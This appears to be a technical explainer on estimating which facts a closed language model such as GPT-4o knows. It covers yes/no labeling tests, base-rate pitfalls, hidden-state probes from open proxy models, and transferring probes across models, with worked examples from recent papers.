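# Estimating what a closed language model knows from proxy models and small probes

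## What can and cannot be seen of a closed model

A closed language model is one that its developer offers as a service while keeping its internal workings private. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models all work this way. Researchers who want to find out what such a model knows can ask it questions, but they cannot examine its internals as they can with a model whose files anyone may download. Some have tried asking such a model a small sample of their questions, then using a second system, which they can run themselves, to predict how the closed model would answer the rest.

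An outsider can find out whether GPT-4o knows that Mass Mental is a band associated with the guitarist Stevie Salas by asking it. That fact comes from DBP100k, a collection of 697,572 facts from Wikipedia. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) wanted a way to cover all of DBP100k and a second collection, YAGO310, which holds 1,089,040 facts. In their main experiments, they asked GPT-4o about one fact in a thousand and tried to predict its answers on facts they had held back. GPT-4o is the target model, the one whose knowledge is in question, and the system that predicts its answers is the proxy.

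### Levels of access

A proxy has to make up for the parts of the target model that an outsider can't see. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers learned in training, determine all these computations. After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

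Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write this last step out. If z is the final hidden state (after a rescaling) and u(t) is the stored vector for token t, then

log P(t) = z · u(t) − C

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every token.

Anyone who has a model's weights, as with Meta's open Llama models, can read z and every hidden state before it. With less access, an outsider sees no hidden states but gets the probability of every token in the vocabulary. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used these probabilities to test early language models with gaps such as "Dante was born in ___", ranking the right word against all the others in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. Commercial interfaces return, at best, log-probabilities for a handful of the most likely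 tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 when a token is certain and negative otherwise.

For a yes/no question, a handful of log-probabilities can be enough. If the target gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, the log-probabilities are −0.105 and −2.303. Subtracting the second from the first cancels C and leaves z · (u(yes) − u(no)) = 2.197. This number measures exactly how far the final hidden state leans towards "yes" over "no". The outsider still cannot see the rest of the vector or any of the layers beneath it.

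At the lowest level of access, the interface returns only text. A "yes" to which the model assigned 90% probability looks the same as one to which it assigned 55%. An outsider can roughly estimate the difference by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this costs many times as much as asking once.

### What current interfaces return

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, developers can request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though they may receive fewer, and support varies by model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them, and Chlenski and colleagues used them to compare those models with open ones. They excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because, they report, neither gives end users log-probabilities.

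According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for log-probabilities when the developer sets "reasoning effort" to "none", so that the model answers without reasoning first. The older gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano return an error. In practice, support seems less reliable than the documentation suggests. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer describes failed requests on GPT-5.2, and another describes a GPT-5.4 interface that returns the log-probability of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives.

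The same rule applies to the next generation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so outsiders get only text from them. One of these two is the model that OpenAI presents as its most intelligent.

Google's support for log-probabilities varies by interface. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a Google tutorial, shows how to get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash through Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. Google Cloud's reference documentation lists both the chosen tokens and the top candidates among the results. But a developer moving to Google's newer Interactions interface reported in a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the relevant settings were missing there.

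A method that has to work on all of these models can therefore require only text answers. Log-probabilities help where they are available, but a developer who relies on them risks losing them in the next version.

### Proxies, probes and scores

Researchers can't read the target's hidden states, so they use vectors from another model. They can feed the sentence about Stevie Salas to an open model and take that model's hidden state. Or they can use a text embedder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector and, because of its training, usually places similar sentences close together. In both cases each fact becomes a list of d numbers, x1 to xd.

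A linear probe turns that list into a prediction. It computes a weighted sum, s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd, and maps it to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−s). This number is the estimated chance that the target knows the fact. Training adjusts the weights w1 to wd until the number is high for facts labeled "known" and low for the others. In this simplest version, the proxy itself does not change.

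A probe with many weights and few examples can fit its training facts almost perfectly and still be useless on new ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore split their sampled facts, using 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings such as the length of training, and 10% as a test set for the final score.

Two scores, accuracy and AUC, show how well a probe works. Accuracy is the share of test facts for which the probe predicts the right label. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen known fact a higher output than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

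The two can come apart, as ten invented test facts show. The target knows eight of them.

| Fact | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's output | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Target knows it? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Every output is above 0.5, so the probe predicts "known" ten times and is right eight times. This 80% accuracy only equals the majority baseline. The AUC compares each of the eight known facts with each of the two unknown ones, which makes 16 pairs. Two known facts (A and B) score higher than C, and six score higher than H, so the probe ranks 8 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUC of 50%. It identifies neither unknown fact, and its scores separate known from unknown facts no better than chance.

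With the open model Llama-3.1-8B as the target and a text embedder named GIST as the proxy, Sharma and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.45% on DBP100k and an AUC of 51.11%. Four other predictors in the same comparison have exactly the same accuracy, with AUCs from about 52% to 65%. The simplest explanation is that all five gave every test fact the same label. That doesn't quite fit the majority baseline of 67.23%, unless the baseline comes from a different set of facts. Either way, a reader who saw only the accuracy would think that the five predictors were equally good and that all of them beat the baseline.

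### The procedure in four steps

With these pieces in place, the general recipe is short. The details below follow Sharma and colleagues.

1. **Sample the facts.** DBP100k stores each fact as a triple, such as (Stevie Salas, associatedBand, Mass Mental). The researchers draw a small random share, typically 0.1%, and keep each type of relation in proportion. They then turn triples into sentences with handwritten templates, one for each relation type. This is feasible because the collection has only 470 relation types for its nearly 700,000 facts.
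2. **Query the target.** They ask GPT-4o whether each sampled sentence is true (or, at random, whether it is false) and demand a yes or a no. The answer gives the fact its knowledge label, "known" or "not known". Other ways of asking can produce other labels.
3. **Train the predictor.** They run the same sentences through the proxy, fit a linear probe to the labels, and score it on the test facts.
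4. **Apply it to facts that nobody has asked about.** The remaining sentences go through the proxy and the probe, with no further calls to GPT-4o.

Sharma and colleagues list the sentence about Mass Mental among their examples of correct predictions for GPT-4o, but they do not record whether the correct prediction was "known" or "not known".

Only the second step involves the target model. The proxy's vector for a sentence would be the same if the target were Claude or Gemini, so anything specific to GPT-4o in the final estimate must come from several hundred yes/no labels, which is little information for a claim about a million facts.

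### Reasons to estimate, and reasons to ask

Sharma and colleagues have two main uses in mind. A company that plans to use a model in medicine or law would like to find the gaps in the model's knowledge before customers do. An estimate over a large collection could show which regions deserve a closer look, even if many individual predictions are wrong.

The other use is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model does not have to rely on memory. If a predictor can identify in advance a question that the model would answer correctly without a document, the software can skip the document and keep the prompt short. Fetching an unnecessary document adds only a few hundred tokens, while skipping a necessary one may produce a wrong answer, so a sensible operator would skip only when the predictor's confidence is very high.

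Outside audits are another reason for making these estimates, and they set a higher standard. Chlenski and colleagues point out that most tools for studying a model's internals need full access, so safety researchers and auditors have to study open models and hope the findings carry over. But an auditor wants evidence about a particular model. A predictor that has only learned that obscure facts are hard for every model could help decide when to fetch a document, but it would give the auditor very little information about that model.

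Asking GPT-4o short questions directly costs little, which weakens the case Sharma and colleagues make for their method based on the expense of querying. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a yes/no prompt takes about 50 tokens and the answer two, a million questions cost $145, of which $125 is for input and $20 for output. A predictor with 90% accuracy would mislabel about 100,000 of those facts. For a fixed list and a single round of yes/no questions, asking the model directly therefore seems better than predicting its answers.

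The cost rises to roughly $1,600 if GPT-4o writes 150 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, and asking each question ten times to check how stable the answer is multiplies that by ten. Newer models cost more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and that model always reasons to some degree. At 200 output tokens per question, a million questions would cost about $10,500. Estimation also has a clear advantage when the facts are not listed beforehand, as in retrieval, where the software must decide about each document before it calls the model.

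A thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o. By OpenAI's definition, a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. From then on, researchers who depend on that interface will be unable to collect new labels from GPT-4o or check predictions against it.

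## Deciding from its answers whether a model knows a fact

A predictor trained on "known" and "not known" labels learns to predict the results of the test that produced them. If that test measures knowledge poorly, the predictor can score well on new facts and still be a poor guide to what the model knows. The choice of test therefore matters before the choice of proxy does, and different tests can give very different results for the same model.

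In their fill-in-the-blank test, Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model supplied the missing word. They wrote one template for each relation and noticed that another wording sometimes worked better, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what a model knows. This argument works when the model chooses among 21,000 words, because lucky guesses are rare. With a yes/no question, a guess is right half the time, so the result can overstate the model's knowledge as easily as understate it.

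### Four ways to label a fact

Sharma and colleagues tried four tests, but they gave GPT-4o only the yes/no test. The prompt for this test contains either "True" or "False", chosen at random. They label a true statement "known" if the model answers "yes" when the word is "True" or "no" when it is "False".

The logit test uses the same prompt but records a number. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it turns the scores into probabilities (the product z · u(t) in the formula given earlier). Sharma and colleagues took the logit of the expected word from Llama-3.1-8B. This number says little on its own, because a model can give high scores to "yes" and "no" at once. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the difference between two words instead, which an outsider can also get from log-probabilities, as shown earlier. The model sees a question with a candidate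 answer and has to judge the answer "True" or "False", which gives

z = logit("True") − logit("False"), p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A difference of 0 gives p = 50%, and a difference of 1 gives p = 73%. This p describes how the model splits its probability between the two words, and is not a confidence level written in the model's answer.

The activation test needs hidden states, so it works only on open models. Sharma and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B each statement without a question. They trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones made by swapping in a random entity. They then used the probe's output as the label for every statement, including the 80% it had trained on. The labels for that 80% therefore partly reflect answers the researchers had supplied.

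In the free-text test, the model answers a request such as "Tell me about Garifuna". Sharma and colleagues took such answers from FActScore, an existing dataset of passages split into single claims and checked against a knowledge base. The passages came from five older models, including ChatGPT and InstructGPT. A supported claim counts as "known" and an unsupported one as "not known". This test needs no access to the model's internals, but "not known" here marks a claim that the model made and the knowledge base did not support, whereas in the yes/no test it marks a true statement that the model rejected. A fact that the model never mentioned gets no label.

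Such omissions are common. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models for everything they knew about people, places, events and other subjects, and compared the answers with Wikipedia and other web pages. The sources supported 84.4% of GPT-5.4's statements, but those statements covered only 26.4% of the facts in the reference collection. No model covered more than 35%. If a researcher counted every omission as ignorance, the best models would appear to know only about a third of these facts, although many of those models would probably give more of them if asked directly.

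### How far the base rate moves

The base rate is the share of facts labeled "known". Sharma and colleagues measured it for GPT-4o using only true statements, once with the model answering directly and once with it reasoning step by step first.

| Collection | Share of facts sampled | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO310 | 0.1% | 44.7% | 56.3% |
| YAGO310 | 1% | 46.2% | 60.7% |
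| DBP100k | 0.1% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| DBP100k | 1% | 39.7% | 59.5% |

Reasoning adds 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the model's weights and the facts stay the same. A claim that GPT-4o "knows" a given share of YAGO310 is therefore incomplete unless it names the test used.

The drop on DBP100k is harder to explain. The smaller sample has about 700 facts and the larger about 7,000, so chance would typically move the first figure by about two points and the second by less than one. The actual difference is 27 points. Scaled up to all of DBP100k, the two figures give estimates of about 464,000 and 277,000 known facts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, falls by a similar amount, from 64.6% to 39.7%, which suggests that the two samples differ in some way. With 470 relation types and only 700 facts, how the software rounds the rare types could matter. But Llama-3.1-8B drops from 63.9% to 42.8%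 on YAGO310, where GPT-4o hardly moves, and it isn't obvious why an uneven sample would affect only one of the models. Sharma and colleagues describe the whole range as roughly 40 to 70% and take it as evidence that the labels are balanced. The width of that range is also a reason not to treat any single figure in the table as GPT-4o's level of knowledge.

Three of the four direct-answer figures are below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. The 46.2% on the larger YAGO310 sample, which has nearly 11,000 facts, is much too low to be due to chance. On facts it didn't know, GPT-4o leaned towards judging statements false instead of guessing evenly. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar claim, but it means that some facts are labelled "not known" because the model was cautious.

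A few of the templated sentences in Sharma and colleagues' list of examples are also wrong or meaningless. One reads "Biddeford is a type of city", though Biddeford is a city in Maine. Another names the Local Government Act 2000, a British law, as a leader from Folkestone and Hythe. A model that correctly calls these statements false gets the label "not known".

### A model that always says "yes"

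The random choice between "True" and "False" affects how many facts a model appears to know. As an extreme case, suppose a model answers "yes" to everything, and researchers ask it about 1,000 true facts. "Yes" is right for the roughly 500 prompts that contain "True" and wrong for the rest, which contain "False", so the model appears to know about half the facts.

The model is labelled as knowing the fact about Mass Mental and Stevie Salas if the software happens to draw "True" for the prompt, and as not knowing it if the software draws "False". The label therefore depends on the draw, not on the model's memory. A text embedder that receives only the statement has no access to the draw, so no probe on its vectors can predict the label better than chance. If the researchers had always asked about "True", the same model would have scored 100%. Randomizing the wording prevents that inflated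 score but adds noise to the individual labels.

The noise also matters in milder cases. If a model answers "yes" regardless of content on 40% of the facts, even an ideal predictor given only the statements will be right on half of those, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

Llama-3.3-70B may be a real example. It scored 52.1% on YAGO310 and 51.0% on DBP100k, and the embedders ranked its labels no better than chance. Sharma and colleagues compare the task to predicting a random number generator. Constant "yes" answers, constant "no" answers or random answers would all produce this pattern. However, a probe on the hidden states of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 67% on the DBP100k labels, which should be impossible if they were pure noise. If the smaller model had read the whole prompt, including the word "True" or "False", its hidden states would have contained the information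 the embedders lacked. The base rates also look doubtful, since they are identical to two decimals in samples that differ tenfold in size. Counting the "yes" answers separately for the two wordings would show whether the model was reading the statements at all.

A simple fix is to ask about each fact twice, with one wording whose right answer is "yes" and one whose right answer is "no", and to label the fact "known" only if both answers are right. A model that always says "yes" then scores zero, but one that guesses at random still passes a quarter of the time.

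False statements help to separate knowledge from a general tendency to accept or reject. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the facts and that it judges any other statement true with probability a, whatever the content. Its scores on true and false statements are then

T = k + (1 − k)a and F = k + (1 − k)(1 − a)

Adding the model's accuracy on true statements, T, to its accuracy on false ones, F, cancels a, the rate at which it accepts statements when it doesn't know the fact. This gives T + F = 1 + k, so the share of facts it knows is k = T + F − 1. A model that scores 70% on true statements and 80% on false ones would know 50% of the facts by this measure. A model that accepts every statement scores 100% and 0%, so k = 0. GPT-4o's 44.7% on YAGO310, measured on true statements alone, could equally come from a model that knows 44.7% of the facts and rejects the rest, or from one that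 knows 10% and accepts 39% of the rest.

The formula assumes that false statements are as hard to judge as true ones, but those made by random substitution are often easier. If the software replaces a guitarist's band with a Japanese prefecture, a model can reject the sentence without having heard of the guitarist. Sharma and colleagues tried false statements but left them out of their main experiments, partly because a connection missing from the database may still be true.

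### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A single answer is a narrow basis for a label. A model might write a wrong name while giving the right one nearly the same probability. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge through a comparison of many possible answers. For a question q, they collect correct and incorrect candidates and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Given a method S that assigns each candidate a score, the degree of knowledge is

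K = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of pairs)

The full definition averages K over all paraphrases of the question, though the experiments used only one wording per question. By this definition, a model has complete knowledge of the fact if K = 1.

The result depends on the method S. An external method uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal method may also use the model's hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

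For example, they ask the open model Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The table gives three scores for each candidate answer: the probability that the model writes it, P(True), which is the probability of "True" when the model has to judge the answer, and the output of a linear probe on the model's hidden states.

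| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K = 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K = 1, even though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe scores all six answers below 0.5, so each one, judged separately, would be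 classified as more likely wrong than right.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe gave a higher K than all three external methods in every combination of model and relation. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

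### Do hidden states know more than outputs?

Later findings differ on how general this gap is. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to pick the right option, and compared them with the models' own choices. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the probes scored 21.3 and 19.6 points higher. They had almost no advantage on tests of knowledge, where the difference was between −0.6 and +0.2 points on social science, STEM, school science and biomedical questions, and reached about three points in the humanities.

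*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for hidden states in five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers over fifty examples, then scored new answers by their position along that direction. This method beat log-probabilities by up to 32 points on school science and general knowledge, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But the baseline was the probability of each answer's text. Gekhman and colleagues found that kind of score weaker than P(True) in every setting, so some of the advantage may come from the weak baseline.

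The small differences that Park and colleagues found don't refute *Inside-Out*. The models in *Inside-Out* answered only about 21% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, and the wrong candidates were plausible mistakes the models had made themselves. Park and colleagues' models already scored between 85% and 91% on multiple-choice school science questions, so a probe could add little. The strongest evidence for hidden knowledge therefore comes from obscure facts and small open models. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models because of the computing required, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the comparison on GPT-4o.

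It is also unclear what such probes detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that some false answers draw on real associations with the subject, and that the hidden states behind them largely overlap with those behind true answers. "BMW" for the B58 looks like such an error. The hidden states behind other false answers are distinct. A probe may thus detect that the model is recalling something, but not whether it is right. Ranking several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, reduces this problem but may not remove it. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, also report that probes for truthfulness generalize only within one type of skill.

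Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer a third reading in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, arguing that the right prompt may draw out facts that seem visible only in a model's hidden states. Their test needs only text answers, so they could apply it to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as well as to open models. They call a fact encoded if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They call it known only if the model also answers four questions about it without the passage. For example, two wordings ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models encode 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but without reasoning they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Reasoning recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but could not recall directly,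 and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. GPT-4o's higher base rates with reasoning may have a similar cause.

### Ignorance, refusal, guessing and unstable answers

An outsider can label what the target model expresses under a stated test. Researchers should state the test's wording, whether the model may reason before answering, how many answers they collected and how they handled refusals. Within those limits, text answers can still distinguish several cases that a single "not known" label would combine.

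Refusals need their own label, which a prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" doesn't provide. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 about 100 people, it returned an empty list for 32, against at most 16 in any other category of subject. They suspect that safety training has made the model withhold answers about people. How often a model answers also depends on its settings. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 subjects blank at low reasoning effort and 15 at high effort. Counting blanks as ignorance would make this change in one setting look like a large gain in knowledge.

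Questions about invented subjects show whether a model guesses, because there are no facts about them to know. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 of these subjects, including a "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A correct answer is better evidence of knowledge when the model rarely invents facts.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a general move towards combining answers over paraphrases and repeated samples, because a single answer depends too much on chance and wording. Calderon and colleagues collect eight answers to each question, and the model passes if more than half of the gradable ones are right. They exclude answers that don't attempt the question or are only partly right. This keeps refusals from counting as errors, but it also means that a model with three correct answers, two wrong ones and three refusals passes with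 60%. Such cases should be uncommon, as the excluded answers make up less than 5% of the total.

Even eight answers leave borderline facts undecided. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and never refuses will get at least five of eight right in about 59% of runs, so the label could easily change if the researchers repeated the test. A model that is right 90% of the time would reach five more than 99% of the time. Recording the share of correct answers instead of just "known" or "not known" preserves this difference for the predictor.

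After these checks, the best behavioral evidence that a model doesn't know a fact is that it attempts an answer, fails repeatedly, and still fails when it has the surrounding passage. The strongest models fail this way on only 2 to 5% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, though the share may well be higher for facts outside Wikipedia. Their full set of questions costs about $500 per model, or 23 cents per fact. They note that using fewer samples and no multiple-choice questions would reduce this considerably. At the full rate, a million facts would cost over $230,000, compared with the $145 calculated earlier for one round of yes/no questions to GPT-4o.

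## Hidden states of an open model as a proxy

Collecting a few hundred labels is feasible even under a careful test. The next choice is the proxy, and one candidate is the hidden state of an open model. The idea came from experiments in which a probe reads the hidden state of the same model whose answers it predicts. These experiments show what a hidden state can reveal in the best case.

### Probes that read the model they predict

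Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to estimate how much a model knows about a subject, such as Napoleon, from the way it processes the name. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the hidden state of the name's last token from three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way up the model. They rescaled the entries to lie between 0 and 1, averaged the three vectors, and trained a linear probe, called KEEN, on the result. One version of KEEN predicts the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. Another predicts the share of claims in a biography written by the model that are supported, as measured by FActScore. For George Washington, Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions correctly, and 74% of the 35 claims in its biography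 were supported.

KEEN's predictions for new subjects correlated with question-answering accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, all now several years old. They correlated with FActScore at 0.66 to 0.77 in the two models tested. At a correlation of 0.64, the predictions account for about 40% of the variation between subjects. Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, a simple measure of fame, correlated with question-answering accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

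KEEN also detected changes in a model. Gottesman and Geva further trained LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 16 percentage points on average, and the unchanged probe's score rose by 18. A proxy cannot detect changes in another model, because Llama's vectors would stay the same if OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

KEEN's main limitation is that it gives one score per subject, so Stevie Salas would get the same score whether the question was about Mass Mental or his birthplace.

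Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made a prediction for each question instead. They took the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. They averaged these vectors over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, giving μ(right), and over the others, giving μ(wrong). A new question with hidden state h then gets the score

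w = μ(right) − μ(wrong), score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. In six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this score predicted success on trivia questions with an AUC of 73% to 83%. About 160 labeled questions were enough for a solid result, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of 48,540.

The researchers also trained predictors on embeddings of the question text from an OpenAI embedder, which has no access to the models' hidden states. On familiar kinds of question, a logistic regression on these embeddings beat the hidden-state score for five of the six models, and a predictor built from decision trees beat it for all six, with AUCs of 83% to 90%. Part of this advantage may come from the more flexible predictors, since the hidden-state score uses only two averages. On other kinds of factual question, the hidden-state score mostly did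 better.

In *FacLens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on the hidden state of the question's last token in four open models. With hidden states from the middle layer, AUCs were 86% to 90% on PopQA, a set of templated questions about people, places and works, but only 69% to 72% on Natural Questions, which Google users wrote. Some of the difference may be due to training set size, which was 2,272 questions for PopQA and about 250 for Natural Questions. Using the last token of the name in the question instead lowered the AUC by 2 to 7 points on PopQA and by 8 to 11 on Natural Questions, so the rest of the question matters, especially when questions vary in form.

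### Moving a probe and predicting another model's answers

Researchers can use one model's hidden states to study another model in two ways, which are easy to confuse. They can train a probe on model A's hidden states and then apply it to model B's. Or they can train the probe on B's answers, with A's hidden states as the inputs both in training and in use.

| | Moving a probe from A to B | Predicting B's answers from A |
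|---|---|---|
| Vectors used in training | A's hidden states | A's hidden states |
| Labels used in training | usually based on A's answers | based on B's answers |
| Vectors used for new facts | B's hidden states | A's hidden states |
| What B must supply | hidden states | answers to a sample of questions |
| Possible if B is GPT-4o | no | yes |

Moving a probe to B saves the work of labeling B's answers, but B must be an open model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FacLens has this limit because it requires access to a model's parameters.

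Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, write the method that works for GPT-4o as

ŷ = f(h(q; M_source))

where h(q; M_source) is the proxy's hidden state for question q, f is the probe, and ŷ is the prediction of whether the target model will answer correctly. They tested it on three open models, so that they could compare the proxy with the target's own hidden states. On factual questions, the best proxy did about as well as the target's own hidden states for two of the three models. This may owe much to the fact that the models mostly get the same questions right.

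### The procedure for GPT-4o

Suppose that the proxy is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Researchers sample the facts and label GPT-4o's answers as before. The steps that involve Llama are:

1. Run the sampled sentences through Llama, without asking it for an answer, and save the last token's hidden state at several layers.
2. For each layer, train a probe to predict GPT-4o's labels from Llama's vectors.
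3. Keep the layer that works best on the validation facts (those set aside for choosing settings), then score its probe once on the test facts.
4. Run the remaining sentences through Llama and apply that probe.

The last token is the usual choice because, in models like Llama, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Stevie Salas is associated with the band Mass Mental", the hidden state at "Salas" is the same whichever band follows, so only the end of the sentence can reflect the whole fact. Wang and colleagues found the last token more reliable than an average over all the tokens.

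Earlier work gives only loose guidance on which layer to use. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that layer 14 of 32 worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, but layer 76 of 80 worked best in Llama 3.3 70B. Those layers were best for predicting each model's own success, and a different layer may be best for predicting GPT-4o's. Sharma and colleagues tried layers 10, 20 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B and reported the best of the three results.

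Choosing the layer on the validation facts avoids inflating the test AUC. With 100 test facts, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about five points. If three layers were equally good and their errors independent, picking the one with the highest test AUC would overstate its AUC by four to five points on average. The real bias would be smaller, because all three layers are tested on the same facts, so their errors are correlated.

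The probe has 4,096 weights but only about 560 training facts if the sample is 0.1% of DBP100k. A penalty on large weights helps to keep it from simply fitting those facts. With "known" as y = 1 and "not known" as y = 0, training then minimizes

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ w²

where p is the probe's output for a fact. The first sum measures the error over the training facts, and the second adds up the squared weights. A larger λ forces the probe to rely on broad patterns. The validation facts can decide the value of λ too.

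Applying the probe to the remaining facts takes little compute. Wang and colleagues report 0.016 seconds per question when reading the middle layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, so a million facts would take about four and a half hours on one processor. Sharma and colleagues' version of this procedure predicted GPT-4o's answers somewhat better than chance.

### Do models organize knowledge in similar ways?

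Llama's hidden states are useful only if they tend to separate facts that GPT-4o knows from facts it does not know. Outsiders can check this only through GPT-4o's answers. They cannot see GPT-4o's hidden states, so they can study whether the two models are alike inside only indirectly, by comparing open models. Most of that evidence comes from training a probe on one open model and applying it to another.

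Corresponding entries in two models' hidden states have no shared meaning, and the vectors may differ in length. When Wang and colleagues applied a FacLens probe directly to another model, the results were poor. They then retrained the small network on vectors from both models but labels from only one. They trained it to predict those labels correctly and to extract features with similar distributions from both models. In the simplest version, this means bringing the two models' average features close together. The retrained probes worked well on the unlabeled model.

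Wang and colleagues also trained a single probe on all four models together and found that it did about as well as four separate ones. They take this as evidence that the models share patterns. But if each model's vectors occupy a separate region, a flexible network can learn a different rule for each region and do just as well. The successful transfer to a model without labels is better evidence of shared patterns.

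Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the problem of mismatched coordinates by describing each question through its distances to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the hidden states from all layers at the end of the prompt into one long vector g(x). For anchors a1 to ak, the new description of x has k entries:

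r_i(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(a_i) / (|g(x)| |g(a_i)|) )

Each entry is the angle between the question's vector and an anchor's vector. Suppose that model A represents the question as (1, 0) and two anchors as (0, 1) and (1, 1). The angles are 90° and 45°. Model B might represent the same three texts as (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (−2, 2). All the coordinates are different, but the angles are the same, so a probe trained on angles in A also works in B.

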